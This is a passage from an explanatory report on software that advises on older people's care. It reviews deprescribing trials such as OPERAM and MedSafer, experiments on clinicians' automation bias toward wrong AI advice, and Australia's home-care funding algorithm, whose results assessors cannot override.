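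Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*, enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. All had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five long-term medicines. The trial randomised by attending doctor so that no doctor treated some patients with the advice and others without it. For patients in the intervention group, every hospital followed the same procedure as the Dutch one, in which a doctor and a pharmacist discussed the software's recommendations with the patient and the attending doctor.

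The whole review took an average of 97 minutes per patient. If the 60-resident home reviewed everyone this thoroughly each quarter, the work would average about an hour a day, compared with six hours for alerts. The reviews would, however, require a doctor and a pharmacist.

After two months, doctors had carried out an average of 1.16 of the 2.75 recommendations made per patient, or about 42%. They followed 65% of recommendations to stop one of two drugs of the same class, but only 13% of those to start a bone-strengthening drug for osteoporosis. Patients who already took nine or ten medicines may not have wanted another, or doctors may have missed a chance to prevent fractures.

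Over the following year, 21.9% of patients in the intervention group and 22.4% in the comparison group were admitted to hospital because of their medicines. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these admissions happened in the two groups, was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.17). Falls and deaths did not differ significantly either. Quality of life after a year was slightly better in the intervention group, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but this was one of many comparisons.

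After two months, 41.8% of patients in the intervention group still took a medicine without a good reason, compared with 42.1% in the comparison group. Errors in how doctors prescribed or monitored necessary medicines were equally common in both groups, as were failures to prescribe useful ones. These results hardly support Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the intervention reduced inappropriate prescribing. Perhaps doctors in the comparison group also stopped unnecessary drugs, or new ones replaced those that patients had given up. The number of recommendations that doctors carry out can therefore exaggerate the software's effect, because it may include changes they would have made anyway.

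OPTICA, described in *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care*, tested the same software with 43 Swiss GPs and 323 of their patients. GPs in the intervention group ran the software themselves and discussed the results with their patients. The software produced 5.4 recommendations per patient. Only seven GPs reported what they had done with the recommendations, for 53 patients. They had followed 28% of the recommendations to stop a medicine (STOPP) and 14% of those to start one (START). GPs who report may follow more advice than those who don't, so the true figures could be lower.

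A year later, medication had become more appropriate for 43% of patients in the intervention group and 41% in the comparison group. The odds ratio was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.87, so the trial does not show whether the software improved prescribing, had no effect or made prescribing worse. The regulator had also required GPs in the comparison group to discuss medication with their patients, which may have narrowed the difference.

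### MedSafer in hospitals and nursing homes

MedSafer, a Canadian program for deprescribing, had a clearer effect on prescriptions. It sorts the medicines a patient might stop by how dangerous they are, and explains how to reduce the dose gradually where necessary. The 2022 trial took place in 11 hospitals, with 5,698 patients aged 65 or over who took at least five medicines and survived to discharge. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which the hospitals started with usual care and switched to MedSafer at different times, in random order. Doctors and hospital pharmacists received the reports, but patients or their carers also received leaflets on deprescribing, so the trial did not test sending advice to professionals alone.

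The share of patients who stopped at least one potentially inappropriate medicine rose from 29.8% to 55.4%, an adjusted difference of 22 percentage points. Of the medicines stopped with MedSafer's help, 93% were still stopped a month after discharge. But adverse drug events in that month were about as common with MedSafer (4.9% of patients) as under usual care (5.0%). The trial found no increase in harm from stopping medicines.

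*Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* (McDonald, Estey and colleagues, 2025) then tested MedSafer in five nursing homes in New Brunswick. The 725 residents had a median age of 84, and 63% had dementia. The homes already reviewed each resident's medicines every three months. During the intervention, prescribers also received MedSafer's report, which a web application produced from the homes' existing records. This removed one of the barriers the Norwegian nurses had named, although half of the prescribers still asked for reports on paper.

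Prescribers stopped or reduced at least one inappropriate medicine for 12.7% of residents in the control phase and 36.4% in the intervention phase. McGill University Health Centre's headline, *MedSafer triples success in reducing inappropriate medications, study shows*, reflects this difference but overstates the program's effect. In a stepped-wedge trial, the control phase comes first, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of the program. Deprescribing was rare everywhere in the first three months, at 1.4% of residents. In the second period, it reached 14.5% in the homes still without MedSafer and 18.9% in the home that had it. In the third, the figures were 10.5% and 17.6%.

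After adjusting for this and other factors, McDonald and colleagues found that MedSafer raised the odds of deprescribing by a factor of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.34). Applying that odds ratio to the control phase's 12.7% would give roughly 19% instead of 36%. MedSafer would then need to be used for about 17 residents, not the four that the paper reports, for one more to have a medicine stopped or reduced. That is still a useful effect for software that works within existing reviews. Emily McDonald and Todd Lee, two of the paper's authors, co-developed MedSafer and license it, so a trial by an independent team would be welcome.

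In the same trial, the adjusted odds of a fall were 1.77 times as high during the MedSafer phase (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.71). This is worrying because preventing falls is a main reason for taking older people off sedatives. McDonald and colleagues suggest that less sedated residents may have moved about more. They also mention the pandemic, which changed staffing, kept relatives away and led to more use of antipsychotics in Canadian homes. The adjustment for time should remove changes that affected all five homes equally, but with so few homes, a staffing problem in one or two could distort the result.

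| Trial | Patients | Who received the advice | Prescribing | Harm, with and without the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENATOR | 1,537 in six European hospitals | Hospital doctors, in a report | About 15% of recommendations carried out | Adverse drug reaction within 14 days: 24.5% and 24.8% |
| OPERAM | 2,008 in hospitals in four countries | Hospital doctors, in discussion with a doctor and a pharmacist | About 42% carried out; no difference between groups in inappropriate prescribing | Drug-related admission within a year: 21.9% and 22.4% |
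| OPTICA | 323 patients of 43 Swiss GPs | GPs, who ran the software | 28% of STOPP and 14% of START recommendations carried out, for 53 patients | No clear difference in falls or fractures |
| MedSafer, hospitals | 5,698 in 11 Canadian hospitals | Doctors and pharmacists; leaflets for patients | At least one medicine stopped for 55.4% of patients, against 29.8% | Adverse drug event within 30 days: 4.9% and 5.0% |
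| MedSafer, nursing homes | 725 in five Canadian homes | Prescribers, at quarterly reviews | Odds of deprescribing 1.58 times as high | Odds of a fall 1.77 times as high |

Three of these trials reported figures on sleeping pills and similar sedatives. In OPERAM, doctors carried out 39% of the recommendations about benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, for patients who had taken them for four weeks or more. In the MedSafer hospital trial, 40% of patients with a questionable prescription for a sedative stopped taking it, compared with 20% under usual care. In the nursing homes, prescribers stopped or reduced sedatives for 17% of the residents who took them, compared with 9% before. The woman in the invented case would therefore most likely still be taking her pill after the software recommended stopping it, with odds of about five to one if she lived in a nursing home.

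### Why better prescribing did not reduce harm

None of the five trials found that the software significantly reduced harm. In SENATOR, the likely explanation is that doctors mostly ignored the reports. Doctors seem to follow more of the advice when a colleague explains it in person. In an earlier trial at a single hospital, a physician applied the same criteria by hand and discussed the advice with colleagues face to face, and they followed more than 80% of it.

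But low uptake does not explain the result of the MedSafer hospital trial, in which many more patients stopped a medicine but adverse events stayed the same. Higher uptake is also not always better. Zazzara and colleagues describe a trial in which software reduced an unwanted drug combination but delayed treatment for patients who needed it immediately, and the investigators ended the trial early. Rules that forbid overrides could cause more such delays.

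Much of the advice concerned medicines that seldom do serious harm. In the MedSafer hospital trial, the software most often flagged stomach-acid drugs, sedatives, gabapentinoids (a group of drugs for nerve pain and epilepsy) and overly strict diabetes treatment. The drugs that commonly caused adverse events after discharge were blood thinners, diuretics, opioids and prednisone. The two lists overlap little, probably because many patients need to keep taking the drugs on the second. Docusate, a stool softener that does not work, was among the medicines that patients gave up most readily. Stopping it saves money and spares patients a pill, but it will not keep them out of hospital. In OPTICA, the most frequent recommendation was a yearly flu vaccination, which made up 17% of the total.

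The trials may also have been too small to find a realistic benefit. In OPERAM, expert reviewers considered 41% of drug-related admissions preventable. Suppose that following every recommendation would have prevented all of these admissions, and that following 42% of the recommendations prevented 42% of them. Drug-related admissions would then have fallen by about 17%, but Blum and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 30% reduction. Their result is compatible with anything from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase, so it rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one.

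The MedSafer hospital trial had a similar problem. Its planners expected 15% of patients to have an adverse drug event in the month after discharge, but only 5% did. The adjusted estimate of the software's effect ranges from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.4, so the trial could not rule out that the software prevented more than half of these events.

McDonald and colleagues think that 30 days may be too short to see the benefits of deprescribing, which is plausible for a drug that slowly weakens bones or memory. But OPERAM followed its patients for a year without finding a benefit. Longer studies also have difficulties, because a patient sees several other doctors over a year, and any of them may restart the old drug or add a new one. Nearly a fifth of OPERAM's patients died within the year, which limited how much they could gain.

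A two-year, German-led trial included 3,904 older patients in general practices. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, reports that 44.6% of patients whose doctors used deprescribing software died or had an unplanned hospital admission, compared with 48.4% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, though patients in the software group took fewer medicines. Blum and colleagues add that the software group did significantly better when the analysis included only patients whose treatment followed the trial's protocol (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.98). Such an analysis can be misleading because doctors and patients who follow a protocol often differ from those who don't.

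The software may not be the main problem. Hospital Healthcare's *study evaluates the effectiveness and safety of prescribing pharmacists in care homes* describes a trial in which pharmacists could change residents' prescriptions themselves, without advice from a program or the need to persuade a doctor. The residents' drug burden, a measure of their exposure to sedatives and similar medicines, fell by 17%, but neither the trial's main outcome nor quality of life, hospital admissions or deaths changed significantly. If these pharmacists did not measurably improve residents' health, sending a report to a doctor, who may be too busy to read it, is unlikely to do much better.

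More intensive support has had better results. Blum and colleagues cite a Danish trial of 1,499 hospital patients in which staff interviewed patients about their medicines and telephoned the patients' other care providers after discharge. Patients given this support had fewer readmissions within 180 days than those given usual care (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.90). Drug-related readmissions fell by a similar amount, but the trial was too small to confirm the reduction. The follow-up may have mattered as much as the changes in medicines, since a caller can also learn of a missed appointment or an infection.

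Deprescribing may also help some older people and harm others, leaving little difference on average. The results on falls are compatible with this. Falls became more common with MedSafer in the nursing homes but somewhat less common in the hospital trial, though not significantly (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.05). A systematic review that McDonald and colleagues cite suggested that deprescribing based on medication reviews could reduce falls and deaths in long-term care. Stopping a sleeping pill should help a woman who can walk safely once she is no longer drowsy, but a resident with dementia who has been too sedated to leave her chair may try to walk for the first time in months and fall. Until larger trials show which residents benefit and which are harmed, a home that follows the software's advice should watch how each resident walks in the weeks after she stops a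 sedative.

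## When professionals accept wrong advice

A nurse who reviews AI recommendations may override good advice, but she may also accept advice she should have rejected, in which case her review does not protect the older person. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, makes this second mistake more likely. FDA cites it as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions.

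*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that can result from relying on AI. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Suppose an AI program recommends that an 82-year-old woman stop her sleeping pill at once. Her nurse passes this on, despite remembering how ill the woman became the last time she stopped abruptly. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt her. If the program flags the sleeping pill but not a second sedative that another doctor prescribed last week, the nurse may assume the other medicines are fine and close the record.

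Errors of commission are easier to study, because a researcher can plant a wrong recommendation and count who follows it.

### How automation bias arises

People who receive a recommendation tend to look for less evidence of their own. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed this tendency to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot on their minds. Skipping it can be reasonable, because if a program is right 19 times out of 20, a nurse who checks every proposal will usually find nothing wrong, and she has other residents to look after.

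People also discount what they can see for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could see the image, so they had the evidence. The gap somewhat overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably helped the radiologists with some mammograms that they would have misread alone.

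The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change the rate of introduced mistakes, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. The 7% understates how readily the experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

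*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. A nurse can check an alert about a resident's temperature with a thermometer, but she has no comparable way to check a prediction that the resident has a 30% risk of going to hospital within a month. The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

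### Experiments with nurses

In the largest of these experiments with nurses or nursing students, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical cases from intensive care (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*). For each patient, they saw vital signs, laboratory results and basic personal data, then rated how concerned they were. They performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

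Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages refer to the ratings of concern, so they do not show how many patients would have gone without help. Only 12 participants were licensed, too few to say much about them separately, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

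The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. When participants saw misleading predictions for these cases, they mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Nurses can therefore fail to catch a program's errors even where their own judgment is stronger, because the program's advice can mislead them.

Analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. The annotations hardly helped, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

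A nursing home that looked only at average performance could miss the harm from wrong predictions. Suppose a program is right in nine cases out of ten, each correct prediction improves a nurse's performance by 60%, and each wrong one reduces it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges). Her average performance would rise by about 43%, even though she would do far worse with one patient in ten than she would have done without the program.

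Nurses do catch some errors. In *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (2023), researchers included a patient whom the model had wrongly identified as pregnant, and the nurse noticed the mistake in each trial. However, the study involved very few nurses, and a pregnancy is easier to check than a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tonight, because a nurse can look for signs of it in the patient's records.

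In interviews for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, most emergency nurses said that they check AI results by hand. They may well do so, but their intention to be careful is weak evidence that they will notice errors. Morey's participants had little to do except study the cases, and they still accepted wrong advice.

The advice may also reach the bedside nurse as an order from a colleague. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada hospital with dangerously low blood pressure. After an electronic system flagged her for sepsis, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told the nurse Adam Hart to take her to a room and start intravenous fluids. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, but they can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys or heart are failing. A nurse who sees signs of kidney or heart failure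 must contradict a senior colleague as well as the software.

### Wrong advice to physicians

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

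The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. This kind of bias would do the most damage in elder care. In a nursing home where most residents are over 80, the program would suggest pneumonia for nearly everyone who is short of breath. A resident with heart failure could then receive unnecessary antibiotics while her heart failure gets worse.

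Later trials used language models, whose fluent text may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of whether physicians rely too much on ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. These recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and no errors for the other.

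Although the physicians were free to ignore the advice, the group shown errors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the three with errors was about 28 points. The comparison group also had ChatGPT's help, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

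In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied advice that came with sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a program called CORA's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

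The 48 decisions in which a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong are the most informative about review. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. Even so, the result is troubling for medication reviews, because a guideline can support a proposal that is wrong for this woman.

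In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, if a wrong one does five times as much harm as a good one does good, the selective reviewer must catch at least 54% of the errors to do better than no review. If she caught 35%, close to the physicians' rate when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, her review would be worth about 305B, compared with 400B for letting everything through. The physicians' true catch rate is probably lower, because the 35% excludes those who had made the same mistake as the program before seeing its answer.

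### Which remedies reduce errors

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the law encourages them. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on. Heatmaps slightly increased the benefit of the accurate model, from 2.9 to 4.4 points. They did not help clinicians recover from the biased models, even when the heatmap showed that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model.

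Much of the support for explanations comes from studies that could not have shown whether professionals accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanations highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not test their decisions. Greater trust is useful when the advice is good, but it makes a wrong recommendation more dangerous. The review also covers an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

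The way AI advice is explained may affect how accurate professionals are. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and a third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the radiologists without AI, by 12.2 percentage points.

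Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis, and 63% to 80% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore no better than the single diagnosis at helping them reject errors. It seems to have helped partly because radiologists followed more of the correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%).

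The poor result for lists raises doubts about American regulation, which favours software that offers several options. Professionals may treat a list as complete and stop thinking of other possibilities. However, Spitzer's lists contained diagnoses, and a nurse choosing between three ways of managing a sleeping pill may behave differently.

There is better evidence for confidence displays. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT had been in standard tests and, for each case, saw an accuracy score and a traffic light, based on the average of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations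 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial measured performance when some of the advice was wrong, so its result is more informative than a rise in trust would be. It does not show which part of the display helped. The errors were also planted in one model's advice, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they tend to make themselves. For example, if all the models used the same outdated medication list, the light would be green for a proposal to stop a drug that the woman no longer takes.

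Another remedy is to have the professional decide before she sees the advice. Chanda's physicians and the pathology experts all did this and still gave up correct answers. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped without solving the problem. It could also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. Chanda's physicians, however, gained almost 12 points from advice they saw afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. The order may therefore matter less than advocates of deciding first hope. Deciding first also takes time, so a nurse could do it for a quarterly medication review,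 but hardly for 120 alerts a day.

Training has not been enough to prevent these errors either. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have prevented a larger drop, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Clinical experience seems to help in some tasks, as it did with the mammograms, but Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes.

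A rule could also require professionals to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a laboratory study with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from automation bias if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Much medication software requires a reason only when a doctor overrides an alert, which makes acceptance the easier choice. A rule meant to reduce automation bias would have to require reasons for acceptance too, at least when a mistake could do serious harm. A nurse might then write that she had checked the date of the woman's medication list. If she can choose "agree with recommendation" from a menu, the requirement will probably achieve little.

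### Loss of skill

All these experiments lasted hours at most, but a nurse may use a program for years and become worse at the judgements she leaves to it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that when doctors at Polish centres worked without AI, they detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the centres had started using AI than before.

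The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Even if AI caused the decline, care work is quite different from endoscopy. An endoscopist performs the same visual search many times a week, and the software takes over part of it each time. A nurse who reviews a few medication proposals a month has fewer habits to lose. The closest parallel in a nursing home may be sensor monitoring. Staff who wait for an alert may look in on residents less often and get less practice at noticing when someone is restless or unusually quiet.

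Beginners could be at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* discusses this concern for trainee doctors, but many of the warnings it cites come from opinion articles and surveys. The risk would matter in nursing homes with many new staff.

If skills decline, a program that is safe when a home introduces it may become less safe as the staff get used to it, even if the software stays the same. Each year, a home could check for this by having nurses review a few residents' medicines without the program and comparing the results with earlier ones.

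### When the software is better than the reviewer

Some critics of human review argue that if the software is more accurate than the nurse, her changes will make its advice worse on average, even if she has no automation bias. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

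Newer comparisons in medicine also mostly find that professionals using AI do no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Everett's trial, physicians working with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not better than the AI alone. GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. CORA's own accuracy works out at about 87.5% on the questions that three of Chanda's physicians rated, while the physicians using it scored 82.6% on the full set.

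A study of real emergency patients supports the same conclusion. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* tested whether triage nurses' predictions could improve those of a machine-learning model. The model alone was right in 86.7% of cases, and a combined vote of the model and nurses was right in 86.2%.

A reviewer can be worth having even if she lowers the program's accuracy, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A nurse who wrongly rejects ten harmless reminders but stops one fatal dose has made the program less accurate, yet most people would still want her to review its advice. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for advice whose errors do little harm.

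Defenders of review also reply that the test cases leave out what a professional learns at the bedside. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant findings. The AI receives all of these findings, and the physician has no chance to notice others. A nurse might know that the woman with the sleeping pill has become unsteady since Tuesday, but a written case would either include this for both the nurse and the AI or omit it for both.

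This is a good reason to doubt that the results apply to a nursing home, though it does not show that review works there. The triage nurses had met their patients and still added nothing to the model, perhaps because a yes-or-no vote captures little of what they knew. The reply is also a stronger argument for having a human gather information than for giving one the final say. An aide could enter that the woman has become unsteady and leave the recommendation to the program. That works only if the aide knows that unsteadiness matters and the program has a place to record it. A nurse with the final say can also act on facts that nobody thought to ask about.

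Evidence from ordinary practice is somewhat more reassuring about automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with those of other doctors. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the AI's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

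None of the experiments described here took place in a care home or tested aides, so their results are an uncertain guide to both. Aides have less clinical training, and inexperienced clinicians seem to accept wrong advice more often. But aides may know that a man has needed a walking frame since last week, even though the program lists him as walking independently. A nursing home could test on paper whether its staff catch such errors before it acts on any of the software's advice. It would show staff recommendations about residents they know, include some with errors that only someone who had seen the resident recently could notice, and count how many of the wrong recommendations staff reject.

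## When staff may not overrule the software

A nurse who notices a mistake in the software's output can protect the older person only if she is allowed to change the result. In Australia, assessors interview older people about the help they need at home, but must accept the level of funding that an algorithm computes from the answers, even if they think it is wrong. In the earlier model, their catch rate is zero, however well they recognise errors. Disputes over an American insurer's software and over home care in Arkansas raise the same problem.

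### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and meals so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor asks the person about their health, daily life and existing help, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. An algorithm uses the answers to assign the person one of eight levels of ongoing funding, worth from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began. It can also assign them to a more basic programme or classify them as ineligible. Another algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

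Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. An official explained in an internal email that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third layer's regression equations, which determine how much each factor counts.

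The department says that the tool is not AI. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO), calls it a rules-based algorithm. The tool allots funding instead of giving clinical advice, so it is not a close parallel to a program that proposes stopping a sleeping pill. But it shows what happens when a trained person who has met the older person cannot correct the software, which could happen just as easily with machine learning.

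Suppose an assessor visits a man of 84 who has dressed carefully and insists he manages well. His daughter says he falls most mornings. The assessor believes the daughter, records the falls and thinks he needs level 5, but the algorithm computes level 3. The assessor must accept level 3. She can correct any answer she entered incorrectly, but if all the answers are right and the formula gives too little weight to falls, she can't change the level.

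The department points out that assessors still use clinical judgement when they complete the questionnaire, which includes 11 clinically validated tools, such as tests of memory and mobility. Their judgement therefore influences the funding, but only through the answers. An assessor who thinks the result is too low may be tempted to exaggerate the man's difficulties until the level rises. She would then be using the discretion that the rules were meant to remove, without leaving a record of it.

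The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that an official told senators that about 24% of assessments took place by phone. An assessor on the phone cannot watch the man in this example get out of his chair, and has to rely on what he or his daughter tells her.

### How assessors lost the override

In 2021, a royal commission on aged care recommended a single assessment process to replace several older ones. The department tested the new questions in a three-month trial in 2023, which produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry found that assessors had used the incontinence and depression questionnaires for under 3% of participants, probably because few met the criteria for them. They had also seldom tested memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

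Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department had not yet settled how much of the final decision a human would keep.

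Guidance from earlier in 2025 led assessors to expect that they could override the algorithm. The department restricted this on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, when it released a new assessment manual. From then on, assessors could override the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department also planned to phone the assessment organisations about the change. According to the talking points for those calls, the computed outcome for ongoing home support "must be accepted by the assessor". The department argued that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level and does not allow a different level to be approved.

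An assessor recommends services and an assessment delegate then formally approves them, but neither may choose a different level of ongoing support. The delegate's approval therefore adds no protection if the formula is wrong.

The department says it has tested the system thoroughly, citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports that it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction or consulted care providers and consumer advocates before removing the override. Both accounts could be true, because the department could have tested the questionnaire on thousands of people without testing what happens when its result is final.

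Politicians soon objected. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool had been used and would give people assessed since November 2025 the right to be reassessed.

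Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill had passed the Senate by early July, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Rae instead promised his own mechanism. On 16 October, the government announced that people in exceptional circumstances would be able to have their results reviewed, which it expects to start in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer a result to the department but still won't be able to change it themselves.

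### What the inquiries found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He found that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they considered an outcome clinically inappropriate. He recommended changing the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision in such cases, or when the outcome was not in the older person's best interests.

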